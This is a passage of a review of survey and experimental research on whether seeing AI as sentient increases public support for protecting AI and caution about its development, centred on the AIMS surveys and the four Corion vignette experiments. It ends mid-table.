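# Does seeing AI as sentient make people want to protect it, and does it also make them more cautious about AI?

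## The question, its terms and how many people see AI as sentient

Attributed sentience is a person's belief or impression that an artificial intelligence (AI) can have positive and negative experiences, such as pleasure and pain, whether or not it can. Psychologists and survey researchers study it mainly for its possible effects. For example, a man who hears from a source he trusts that the assistant on his phone feels pain may say that nobody should mistreat it and that companies should not build any more assistants like it. He can hold both views at once, even though the second would keep such assistants from existing.

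The question contains two causal claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that seeing an AI as sentient increases support for protection, meaning agreement that people should shield AI from harm, through anything from a norm against cruelty to legal rights. The second is that it increases caution, meaning support for limiting AI development through bans, slowdowns or required safeguards. Neither claim implies the other. Protection and caution might both increase, only one might change, or one might increase while the other falls, if sympathy weakens the wish for limits or fear reduces sympathy.

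Caution is also different from perceived threat, the belief that AI may harm people now or in future. A person may feel threatened by AI but oppose a ban because they expect rival countries to ignore it, or feel no threat but support a ban because they think it wrong to create something that can suffer.

### Sentience, consciousness, autonomy and mind

Sentience, as used here, is the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about "subjective experience", which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, by perceiving or by feeling. They use "sentience" in the same sense as this report, and "consciousness" more broadly to mean the capacity for any subjective experience. A machine that saw colours but found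 nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. Some pollsters ask about consciousness and others about sentience, so their percentages are not interchangeable.

Autonomy is the capacity to set goals and act without being directed. Something can have either autonomy or sentience without the other. A newborn baby feels pain but sets hardly any goals, while a trading program might choose its own trades all day and feel nothing. Films tend to show the two together, however, and a reader who learns that an AI has feelings may assume that it also has plans. Researchers who want to know the effect of sentience alone have to describe the two separately.

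Psychologists call it mind perception when people attribute mental capacities to something, whether a person, a dog or a chatbot. They often divide these capacities into two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience covers feelings such as pain, pleasure, hunger and fear. Agency covers planning and acting, including reasoning, self-control and carrying out intentions. Seeing AI as sentient means attributing experience to it, and judging it to be autonomous is close to attributing agency.

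The two dimensions matter because they bear on different moral roles. A moral patient is something that others can wrong, while a moral agent can itself do wrong and fairly be held responsible for it. An infant is only a patient, but a healthy adult is both. Giving something moral consideration means treating it as a patient, whose interests matter for its own sake.

People tend to favour protecting a hypothetical AI that can feel, but they also expect it to behave responsibly and are split over whether anyone should build it. Dreksler and her co-authors asked respondents to imagine an AI that they were confident had subjective experience. More of the public agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give to pets. A strong majority also wanted it held accountable for its actions and expected it to be honest and fair. Support was weakest for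 granting it autonomy, civil and political rights, or "computing rights" such as access to energy. When asked whether developers should never choose to build such systems, 41% of the public agreed and 31% disagreed.

### Telling an effect from a correlation

Survey answers like these show what people think about an AI that can feel. They don't show whether its ability to feel influenced those answers, since the same people might have answered similarly about an AI that felt nothing. To test that, researchers use vignette experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different descriptions and then compare their answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, science-fiction habits and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

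A correlation is weaker evidence because it shows that two things vary together but not why. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming questioned 300 people in the US about ChatGPT, and the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, reported that those who used it more also attributed more consciousness to it. Colombatto took this as a sign that conversation alone can lead people to see a mind. That may be right, but people already inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT might also enjoy it more and so use it more. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

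Experimenters usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people who read about a sentient AI average 4.75 on a seven-point scale of support for protection, people who read about a non-sentient one average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The averages then differ by half a standard deviation, so d = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts about 69% of the first group above the average of the second, so the two groups still overlap a great deal.

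### The AIMS survey

Much of the polling on this subject comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) covers the first wave, for which the researchers surveyed 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruited the participants, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They registered their hypotheses and predictions before they saw the data. The public gave sentient AI more moral consideration than the researchers had expected.

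ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between that wave and the next. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) gave almost the same questionnaire to 1,169 adults in April and May 2023. A supplementary wave that year brought the total for 2021 and 2023 to 3,500. Respondents read a definition of sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, so a "yes" should mean more than that an AI seems clever.

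Most of the survey's items are statements that people agree or disagree with on a six-point scale, or they can choose "no opinion". The published percentages leave out everyone who chose "no opinion", so if 40 people in a hundred agree with a statement, 40 disagree and 20 have no opinion, the reported agreement is 50%. This is a reasonable convention, but it makes opinion look firmer than it is on a subject most people have seldom thought about.

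The researchers also average related items into indices. They count their index of caution towards artificial sentience as part of "practical moral consideration", which covers actions and policies that might benefit sentient AIs. Perceived threat has a separate index under a different heading. A person who wants to ban sentient AI therefore scores higher on moral consideration, whether she is thinking of the AI's suffering or her own safety.

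The mind perception index covers thinking as well as feeling. It rose between 2021 and 2023, one of only nine statistically significant changes among 93 comparisons. The rise was clearest in the belief that current AIs can think analytically, which is a judgement about agency, so it does not show a growing belief that AI can suffer.

### How many people see AI as sentient

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 18.8% of respondents said that some robots or AIs that exist now are sentient, 42.2% said that none are and 39.0% were not sure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports similar results from the next wave, in November and December 2024. Of 1,099 adults in that nationally representative sample, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. The fall of not quite two points in "yes" answers is well within chance for samples of this size. More people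 thought sentient AI was possible than thought it already existed, with 35% saying it was possible, 25% saying it was not and 40% unsure.

The large undecided group is probably the most important part of this result. About one adult in six saw AI as sentient, and more than twice as many were undecided. A vignette that describes an AI as sentient may therefore be giving a view to people who had none, which is easier than changing a settled one.

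Other ways of asking give very different totals.

| Who asked | When and whom | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues | Late 2024, 1,099 US adults | Are any current AIs sentient? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024, 825 US adults | How probable is it that AI has subjective experience now? | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Published 2024, 300 people in the US | How far is ChatGPT capable of consciousness? | Two-thirds gave it some degree |
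| CIP | People in over 70 countries | Have you felt that an AI truly understood your emotions or seemed conscious? | 36.3% yes |

The gap between 17% and two-thirds comes largely from the form of the question. Colombatto and Fleming let people answer on a scale, and the two-thirds includes anyone who attributed even a little consciousness to ChatGPT. The University of Waterloo's announcement quotes Colombatto as saying that AI consciousness is "already a reality" for most of the general public, but the answers don't support a claim that strong. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026), an overview by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes the same result as a willingness to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness. It also cites an earlier study in which most respondents attributed at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner.

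In 2024, half of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues put the chance that current AI has subjective experience at 5% or less. The mean was 16% because a minority gave much higher figures. AI researchers gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median of 1% and a mean of 12%. Both groups expected the chance to grow, and the public's median rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. The survey also asked how confident respondents would have to be that an AI had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, far above the 5% median for current AI.

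The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) instead asked whether people had felt that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious. A person can feel understood by an AI while believing that it feels nothing. Because the question covers either experience, the share who felt that an AI seemed conscious can be no larger than the share who said yes. The differences between regions may be more informative. Asked whether they would always see AI as a well-oiled machine and not believe in its consciousness, 93 to 100% agreed in Arabic-speaking regions and 19 to 22% in Southern Europe. The AIMS percentages describe the United States, and there is little reason to assume they hold elsewhere.

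They may also be out of date. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and about a quarter now use them daily. Only 10% said they used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, used a broader category and found that 27% of internet-using adults had social interactions with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Among people who regularly used chatbots this way, 43% felt that AI understands them as a person. None of these questions is about sentience, but the rise in use means that many more people have now had the kind of conversation that might suggest AI is sentient.

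It is hard to tell whether the extra use has raised the share of people who see AI as sentient. Colombatto and Fleming's correlation suggests that it would, but the 2024 AIMS data suggest otherwise. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. This group was far more familiar with AI: 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% of the national sample. Yet only 11% of them thought that sentient AI already existed, and 64% said that it did not. They were also more educated, more liberal and less religious than the national sample, so familiarity may not be why so few believed it, but greater familiarity does not necessarily raise belief.

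The comparison with Prolific matters beyond this one percentage because much of the research on how people see AI minds recruits there. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI than the national sample, perceived less threat from it and were less cautious about it, and these gaps remained after adjusting for demographics. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between two groups of Prolific users, but it does not make their average answers representative of the country. The size of the effect may also differ nationally if people who start out less concerned and less afraid react differently to news of a sentient AI.

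## Four experiments that measured both responses

To find out whether seeing AI as sentient increases both support for protecting it and caution about it, researchers need to measure both responses in the same people after the same description. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four vignette experiments that did this with 2,702 US adults, all recruited through Prolific. The peer-reviewed version came out in April 2026 in the proceedings of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

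The "mental models" in the title are people's ideas of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. The researchers thought that stories about AI had led people to conflate autonomy and sentience, so they varied both. Before each experiment, they registered their predictions that either capacity would increase how much mind people saw in the AI, how much moral consideration they gave to AIs and how threatening they found them. They also predicted that an AI with both capacities would produce the strongest reactions and an AI with neither the weakest.

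### What people mean by "sentient"

The researchers first ran three pilot studies, with 374 people in all, to learn what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to people outside the field. In the first, 124 participants wrote their own definitions of both words and judged possible names for an AI. They described autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decisions and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness.

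Another 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with each word. Their idea of autonomy was narrow and close to the scholarly one: free will, independence from others, self-control, and the ability to change one's goals and make one's own choices. Their idea of sentience was broader, centred on pain, pleasure and moods but also including self-awareness, reflection on one's own thoughts, human-like intelligence, being alive and, as with autonomy, free will.

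Because of the overlap on free will, a person who hears that an AI is sentient may also think it has its own purposes. If she becomes alarmed, either belief could be the reason. A third pilot, with 150 people, tested draft descriptions meant to keep the two capacities separate, and the results supported the wording.

### Corion and the cool breeze

In the main experiments, participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. Experiment 1 varied Corion's autonomy. One group read seven statements describing it as autonomous, including that it could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently of others. The other group read seven matching statements about a Corion that could never turn itself on and did not act independently. Because the statements matched, the two descriptions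 differed in little besides Corion's autonomy.

Each list ended with a short story about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze cooled the room, abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat, and kept reading about the world for a long time. The other Corion was off when the breeze came, could not respond, and stayed off until someone switched it on for a new calculation.

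Experiment 2 used the same procedure but varied sentience instead. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, enjoyed the cool for the rest of the day and stayed mildly content long afterwards. Its moods could range from slight irritation to intense excitement. The non-sentient Corion felt nothing, had no moods and could not perceive the room.

Pauketat and colleagues define sentience as the capacity to sense and feel, which is broader than the capacity for pleasure and pain. Their sentient Corion also had "unlimited sensing capacities", while the non-sentient version had no senses. Participants may therefore have been reacting partly to Corion's unlimited senses, which could be worrying even in a machine that felt no pleasure. The experiments cannot separate this from a reaction to its pleasure. They also had no group that read nothing about Corion's capacities, so each effect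 is the difference between responses to an AI that clearly has a capacity and responses to one that clearly lacks it.

After the facts, participants read a story about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss told Corion that it was to blame for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Every participant read this story, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups. But it shows Corion as a worker with a grievance and never as a danger to anyone. A story in which Corion deceived its boss might have made participants more afraid.

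### How the researchers measured each response

Participants first rated Corion on sliders from 0 to 100. Six questions covered its sentience, such as its ability to feel pain, and six covered its autonomy, such as its ability to decide its own goals. Another six formed an established mind perception scale that combined questions about feeling and thinking. These answers show whether people accepted the description and what else they inferred from it.

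Participants answered the remaining questions, which were about robots and AIs in general, on scales from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These questions formed four measures, which participants completed in random order.

| Measure | Items | Example | Which response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Treatment | 6 | "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" | Support for protection |
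| Scope of Justice | 3 | "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to robots/AIs too" | Moral consideration |
| Perceived Harm | 3 | "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" | Perceived threat |
| AI Caution | 3 | "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans" | Caution |

Another Moral Treatment item is the statement that it is wrong to physically damage robots or AIs without their consent. The measure is thus about decent treatment, which is closer to a norm against cruelty than to legal rights. Someone could score high on it and still think it absurd to let an AI own property.

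Participants read about one assistant, Corion, but all four measures were about "robots/AIs". A participant may decide that Corion deserves respect, or that it is unnerving, without changing her mind about machines in general. The effects on these measures are therefore probably smaller than the effects on attitudes to Corion would have been.

The second causal claim, that seeing AI as sentient makes people more cautious about it, rests entirely on the AI Caution measure. This measure averages support for global bans on developing sentience in AI, on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids. Two of these bans would stop people from merging with machines. None concerns slower development, safety testing or a limit on how capable AI may become. A person who wants strict rules for AI companies but has no objection to brain implants would score low.

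However, people tended to answer the three items alike. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, was at least .90 out of a maximum of 1 for AI Caution in every experiment. Many people seem to hold a general attitude to bans on exotic technology and apply it to all three items.

The sentience item poses another problem, because half the participants in Experiment 2 had just read about sentience. Pauketat and colleagues repeated their analysis without the item and got consistent results, so that item alone did not produce the pattern. But the remaining items measure attitudes to enhanced humans and hybrids, and the dropped item was the most relevant to whether people want to stop companies from building AI that can feel.

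### Sentience alone and autonomy alone

The researchers advertised each experiment only as a "Social Science Study", so people with strong views on AI had no special reason to join. Participants were about 40 on average and leaned somewhat liberal. Roughly half owned a robotic or AI device.

Experiment 2 had 256 participants after the researchers excluded 20 people who failed an attention check. The 123 participants who read about the sentient Corion rated its sentience at 69 on average on the 100-point scale, compared with 6 in the other group. They also rated its autonomy about 37 points higher (d = 1.64), although they had not been told that it could act by itself. This is what one would expect from the pilots.

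The differences on the four attitude measures were far smaller. People who had read about the sentient Corion scored about 0.4 of a point higher on Scope of Justice (d = 0.26, p = .036), about 0.5 higher on Perceived Harm (d = 0.32, p = .011), about 0.6 higher on AI Caution (d = 0.30, p = .016) and about a third of a point higher on Moral Treatment (d = 0.24, p = .054). The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the description had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05, so the Moral Treatment difference narrowly missed significance.

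In Experiment 2, people who read about an AI that could feel were more inclined to treat AIs fairly, more worried about harm from them and more willing to support bans. Taken alone, this result supports both causal claims, but the study's later experiments make the tension between sympathy and alarm less certain.

The evidence was weak, though. The p values for the four attitude measures ran from .011 to .054, all fairly close to the .05 threshold. The researchers had also chosen the sample size to detect a medium effect, around 0.5, and the effects on attitudes were about half that. With 256 people, a true effect of 0.3 would reach significance only about two times in three. The Moral Treatment result, which narrowly missed significance, is therefore not evidence that sentience has no effect on it, and the positive results on harm and caution needed testing in a larger sample.

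Experiment 1 tested the effect of autonomy, with 254 participants. People who read about the autonomous Corion scored significantly higher than the other group on Moral Treatment (d = 0.44), Scope of Justice (d = 0.33) and Perceived Harm (d = 0.28). AI Caution hardly differed between the groups (d = 0.12, p = .335). Those who read about the autonomous Corion also rated its sentience about 30 points higher, so people inferred sentience from autonomy as well as autonomy from sentience.

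In both of these experiments, the researchers departed from their registered plan in one way. They had planned to adjust for participants' tendency to treat non-human things as human and their belief that machines can have spirits. The data failed a statistical assumption behind the adjustment, so they presented simple comparisons as the main results and put the adjusted results in a supplement. The change gives little reason for concern, because the two sets of results agreed and random assignment already balances such traits on average.

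### Crossing the two capacities

Because readers of Experiment 2 had inferred autonomy from sentience, its results could not show which of the two had made AI seem more harmful. In Experiment 3 the researchers therefore told every participant about both. They crossed the two descriptions to make four versions of Corion, an arrangement known as a 2x2 design:

| | Not sentient | Sentient |
|---|---|---|
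| **Not autonomous** | Neither capacity | Sentience only |
| **Autonomous** | Autonomy only | Both capacities |

Participants read the autonomy facts and the sentience facts on separate pages, then side by side. Next, they read a merged version of the breeze story. In the version with both capacities, Corion turned itself on, felt intense pleasure at the cool air, decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations, and stayed content for a long time.

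The final sample was 741 people, with 173 to 200 in each group. To estimate the effect of sentience, the researchers compared the 356 people who read about a sentient Corion, autonomous or not, with the 385 who read about a non-sentient one. They tested the effect of autonomy on the same 741 people, grouped by whether the Corion they read about was autonomous.

Sentience again increased moral consideration, this time with strong evidence (p < .001 for both Moral Treatment and Scope of Justice). But it no longer had a detectable effect on Perceived Harm (p = .822), and its effect on AI Caution reversed. People who read about a sentient Corion supported bans slightly less than the others did (p = .037).

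Pauketat and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggested that the arrival of ChatGPT had changed the context in which people answered, or that their materials had conflicted with some readers' view that sentience includes autonomy. The first three experiments had labelled the facts with the words "autonomy" and "sentience". For Experiment 4, the researchers removed the labels, roughly doubled the sample and kept everything else the same.

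They recruited 1,530 people and kept 1,451, after dropping those who failed the attention check and 13 whose answers were lost to a technical error. Moral Treatment and Scope of Justice were again higher for the sentient Corion (p < .001 for each). Neither Perceived Harm (p = .230) nor AI Caution (p = .869) differed significantly. Across the three tests, sentience increased support for bans in one, reduced it in another and did not significantly change it in the third.

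Describing AI as autonomous had more consistent effects. It increased Perceived Harm in all three experiments that tested it (p = .025, .001 and .043). It did not affect AI Caution in any of them, even though people who see more harm in AI tend to support bans more.

The researchers used both Perceived Harm and AI Caution to test their predictions about threat. Their summary lists the prediction for autonomy as supported in every experiment, but only the part about Perceived Harm was. Describing an AI as autonomous did not make people want to restrict AI in these experiments, though someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that it did.

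Crossing the descriptions of sentience and autonomy also weakened people's tendency to infer one from the other. People who read about a sentient Corion still rated it as more autonomous than others did, even when the text stated whether it could act by itself. The published statistics imply that this difference was about d = 0.45 in Experiment 3 and 0.43 in Experiment 4, compared with 1.64 in Experiment 2. The later experiments therefore come closer to testing sentience by itself, but they don't fully isolate it.

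### Putting the results on one scale

The paper describes the first two experiments with Cohen's d, but for Experiments 3 and 4 its text gives F values. An F value compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them, and it grows with the size of the sample, so the F values from two experiments are not directly comparable. When two groups are about equal in size, a simple formula converts F to d:

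d = 2 × √(F / error degrees of freedom)

The error degrees of freedom are the number of participants minus the number of groups, which gives 737 for Experiment 3 and 1,447 for Experiment 4. For Moral Treatment in Experiment 3, F was 30.91. Dividing that by 737 gives 0.0419, the square root of which is 0.205, and doubling this gives a d of 0.41. In Experiment 4, F was 27.98, and the same calculation gives a d of 0.28.

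An average across experiments should give more weight to the larger ones. Weighting by sample size, the effect of sentience on Moral Treatment is:

(256 × 0.240 + 741 × 0.410 + 1,451 × 0.278) / 2,448 = 0.31

The steps are the same for every attitude measure in the table. The conversions and weighted averages are recalculated from the published statistics and do not appear in the paper. F gives the size of a difference but not its direction. Where a converted difference was too small to distinguish from zero, it is marked with ±, and the average is a range that allows for either direction.

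| Capacity and measure | First test | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience: Moral Treatment | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Sentience: Scope of Justice | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Sentience: Perceived Harm | 0.32 | ±0.02 | ±0.06 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| Sentience: AI Caution | 0.30 | −0.15 | ±0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |
| Autonomy: Moral Treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
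| Autonomy: Scope of Justice | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Autonomy: Perceived Harm | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Autonomy: AI Caution | 0.12 | ±0.06 | ±0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 |

The first test is Experiment 2 for sentience and Experiment 1 for autonomy. Each average comes from nearly 2,450 people, so its margin of sampling error is about ±0.08.

Sentience had a small to medium effect on moral consideration, and the results of the three experiments differ about as much as chance would produce in samples of these sizes. With an effect of 0.31, roughly 62% of the people who read about a sentient Corion scored above the average of those who read about a non-sentient one. That shift is modest, but participants read only about a page of text on a single imaginary machine, and the questions they answered were about machines in general.

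The average for caution is practically zero, but it combines opposite results that partly cancel out. Experiments 2 and 3 differ by about 0.45, roughly three times the standard error of that difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Something about the text, the timing or the participants probably changed between them. Because the results differ so much, the average describes these three experiments but may not predict the result of a fourth.

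Experiment 4 deserves the most trust here because it was the largest, and its result does not depend on opposite effects canceling out. The difference in AI Caution was about 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.10. An effect of the size found in Experiment 2 is well outside that range. So anyone who cites Experiment 2 as evidence that seeing AI as sentient makes people want bans has to explain why the effect did not appear in Experiment 4, which had a sample more than five times as large.

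Experiment 2 could be defended as closer to ordinary life. A person who hears that a chatbot has feelings isn't usually also told that it cannot turn itself on. She makes her own assumptions about what else it can do, as the participants in Experiment 2 did, and those assumptions may be alarming. On this view, Experiments 3 and 4 measure the effect of sentience when other beliefs are held fixed, while Experiment 2 measures what happens when someone comes to believe that an AI can feel. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one experiment with 256 people and results close to the threshold for statistical significance.

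The table gives only weak support to the claim in the paper's abstract that sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did. The averages were higher for sentience (0.31 against 0.26 for Moral Treatment, and 0.25 against 0.18 for Scope of Justice), but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The claim that autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did is better supported, since autonomy increased Perceived Harm every time and sentience did so only once.

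### Why the paper's overall effect is so much larger

Pauketat and colleagues also did their own meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from several studies. They found an average effect of d = 0.90 for sentience and d = 0.70 for autonomy, and concluded that sentience has the greater influence on how people react to AI. An effect of 0.90 is large by the usual rule of thumb, and readers who see it without context might conclude that sentience greatly increases both protection and caution.

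The analysis does not show this, because it pools all seven outcomes from all four experiments. Three of those outcomes are ratings of Corion's own mind: its sentience, its autonomy and how much mind it has. People who have just read that Corion feels pleasure naturally rate it as better able to feel, and the effects on that rating ran from about 2.6 to 3.4. The researchers' conclusion held when they removed the sentience and autonomy ratings, but they kept the mind perception scale, which also includes questions about feelings.

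By the same conversion as before, the nine effects of sentience on judgements of Corion's mind average about 2.0, while the twelve effects on the four attitude measures average about 0.18. The overall figure of 0.90 therefore does not describe either group of effects well, though it suits the researchers' purpose of comparing the general influence of two descriptions.

### One capacity is enough for moral consideration

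The averages for sentience in Experiments 3 and 4 combine people who read about an autonomous Corion with people who read about a non-autonomous one. They don't show that the effect of sentience on moral consideration depended on whether Corion was also autonomous (a statistical interaction). In Experiment 3, this interaction appeared for Scope of Justice (p = .031) but not clearly for Moral Treatment (p = .100). In the larger Experiment 4, it appeared for both (p = .001 and p = .003, respectively).

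An AI with both autonomy and sentience gained much less moral consideration than the separate gains for the two capacities added together. The table below, again a recalculation, shows the approximate pattern reconstructed from the published F values for Experiment 4. Each figure is the gap in standard deviations between one version of Corion and the version with neither capacity.

| What Corion had | Moral Treatment | Scope of Justice |
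|---|---|---|
| Neither capacity | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy only | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Sentience only | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Both capacities | 0.52 | 0.42 |

For Moral Treatment, the separate gains add up to 0.83, but the gain for the Corion with both capacities was only 0.52. For Scope of Justice, autonomy added almost nothing once Corion could feel. In the researchers' own comparisons of the four groups, moral consideration was significantly lower for the Corion with neither capacity than for any other, but not significantly higher for the Corion with both than for those with one. This contradicted the prediction that the combination would produce the most moral consideration.

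In Experiment 4, mind perception differed significantly among all four versions and was highest for the Corion with both capacities. So people noticed the extra capacity but gave it little extra moral weight. Perhaps they consider only whether something can be wronged, and either feelings or a will of its own is enough for them to decide that it can.

The same numbers could also mean that the description of the Corion with neither capacity lowered moral concern. It says at length that this Corion cannot sense, feel, set a goal or even switch itself on, which may make moral concern look foolish. That effect would then explain the higher scores for the other Corions as much as anything their descriptions added.

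There was no interaction for Perceived Harm or AI Caution in either experiment. In Experiment 3, people who read about a Corion with both capacities saw more harm in AI than those who read about one with sentience only or with neither capacity (p = .049 for each). In Experiment 4, which had twice as many participants, no two of the four groups differed significantly on either measure. These results give at most partial support to the prediction that an AI that both feels and governs itself would seem the most threatening, and no support to the researchers' related prediction that an AI with neither capacity would seem the least threatening.

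## How attributed sentience changes support for protecting AI

The Corion experiments showed that people who read about an AI that can feel become somewhat more concerned for AIs in general. The usual explanation has four steps. A person notices a sign of feeling, such as a cry of pain or a plain statement that the machine suffers. She infers that the machine has experiences. Since experiences can be bad, she concludes that people can harm it. She then wants it protected because she thinks it wrong to harm something for no good reason.

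Some people who see an AI as sentient also want to protect it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who argued in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection, and who lost his job over it. Other people may not want to protect a machine that cries out in pain, either because they think the cry is a recording or because they believe the machine suffers but don't mind.

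### From a cue to a belief

People are far more willing to believe that an AI can feel when a researcher tells them so than when the AI does. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes an experiment in which Caviola and Allen instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to act as though it were sentient. Participants played a game in which they could earn more money by "harming" it. The AI described its suffering at length and pleaded with them to stop if they harmed it, and thanked them just as elaborately if they held back. Participants tended to think its pleas were pretence, and their average rating of its capacity to suffer went from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 after it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as a human).

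Telling people that experts consider an AI sentient also did little to convince them. Ladak and Caviola asked participants to imagine that in the year 2200 they have an hour-long video call with a new colleague, Emma, who is warm, friendly and just like a human. They then learn that Emma is an AI, and that experts unanimously agree she has real feelings. Participants still rated her as less sentient than an ant, with 70% giving the ant the higher rating. Imagining a year of working with Emma raised her rating only slightly. Giving her either a lifelike robot body or a digital copy of a human brain also raised it only slightly, but enough to match the ant's.

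Corion, a machine much less human than Emma, averaged 69 out of 100 for sentience. The questions probably explain much of the difference between the two. Corion's readers only rated abilities that the text had just listed, whereas Emma's raters judged how far she had "real feelings" and rated an ant, a chimpanzee and a human on the same scale. A reader can accept that Corion feels pleasure, as they would accept that a character in a novel is jealous, without believing that any machine could. In Ladak and Caviola's research, 44% thought that AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% considered it possible.

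### From feeling to harm

There is better evidence that people who do attribute feelings to a machine worry more about harming it. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021), a review of research up to 2020, describes several experiments in which people gave robots more moral consideration if the robots had greater emotional or mental capacities, or objected aloud when harmed.

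In one of these experiments (Lee and colleagues, 2019), participants gave more moral consideration to robots that could feel, while the ability to think and reflect made no difference, according to *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024). The chain predicts this, since no one can cause pain to a machine that only thinks. The Corion results fit the chain less well, because autonomy alone raised moral consideration nearly as much as sentience did.

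How people treat a machine also affects what they think it feels. Tanibe and colleagues found in 2017 that people who watched someone help a damaged robot then attributed more experience to it and gave it more moral consideration. Pauketat and colleagues cite similar work in which people saw more mind in a robot after imagining others treating it kindly. A correlation between seeing an AI as sentient and wanting to protect it could therefore arise even if the wish to protect came first.

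Pauketat and colleagues ran a path analysis on their fourth experiment to estimate how much of the effect of what participants read on their moral consideration passed through how sentient and autonomous Corion seemed. The results suggested that these perceptions contributed to the rise in moral consideration. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they could randomise only what participants read, not how they rated Corion. Someone fond of machines may give Corion a high rating for feelings and also want robots treated well, without one causing the other. The researchers also did not separately measure whether people thought Corion could be harmed, though a question about its ability to feel pain comes close.

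Participants give up nothing by saying that an AI deserves respect. Sari Nijssen of Radboud University, Markus Paulus of LMU Munich and their colleagues set a harder test by asking whether participants would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or an obvious machine, and some participants first read a story that described the robot as having an inner life. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) reports that the more feelings people attributed to the robot, the less willing they were to sacrifice it. Many said they would let the injured humans die or suffer instead, although LMU gives no figure.

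According to Radboud's announcement, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), the stories presented the robot as a conscious being with thoughts and experiences as well as pain and emotions. LMU adds that some showed it as compassionate, so a participant might have spared the robot for its kindness rather than its feelings. The last two Corion experiments isolate sentience better because they varied it separately from autonomy.

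### Comparing feeling with other features

If people are kind to a companion robot, they might be responding to its human face, its speech, its ability to notice its owner's moods or its obedience. Researchers can separate the effects of these features with a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Ladak, Harris and Anthis ran one with 1,163 US participants from Prolific. Each participant saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings", with their features side by side in a table, and said which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm.

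The experiment covered 11 features, of which each participant saw seven. Most had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". A computer drew the levels at random, so one being might express strong emotions, have no body and cooperate somewhat, while the being it was paired with expressed none, had a human-like body and cooperated fully. Over 30,238 descriptions, the random draw evened out the other features between beings that expressed strong emotions and those that didn't, so any difference in how often participants chose the expressive beings came from the emotions.

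That difference was 22.1 percentage points. Each level appeared about equally often, so a difference of this size means participants chose the most expressive beings about 61% of the time and those that expressed no emotion about 39% of the time. The table gives the effect of each feature at its highest level.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | Not at all | 23.7 |
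| Expresses emotions | Not at all | 22.1 |
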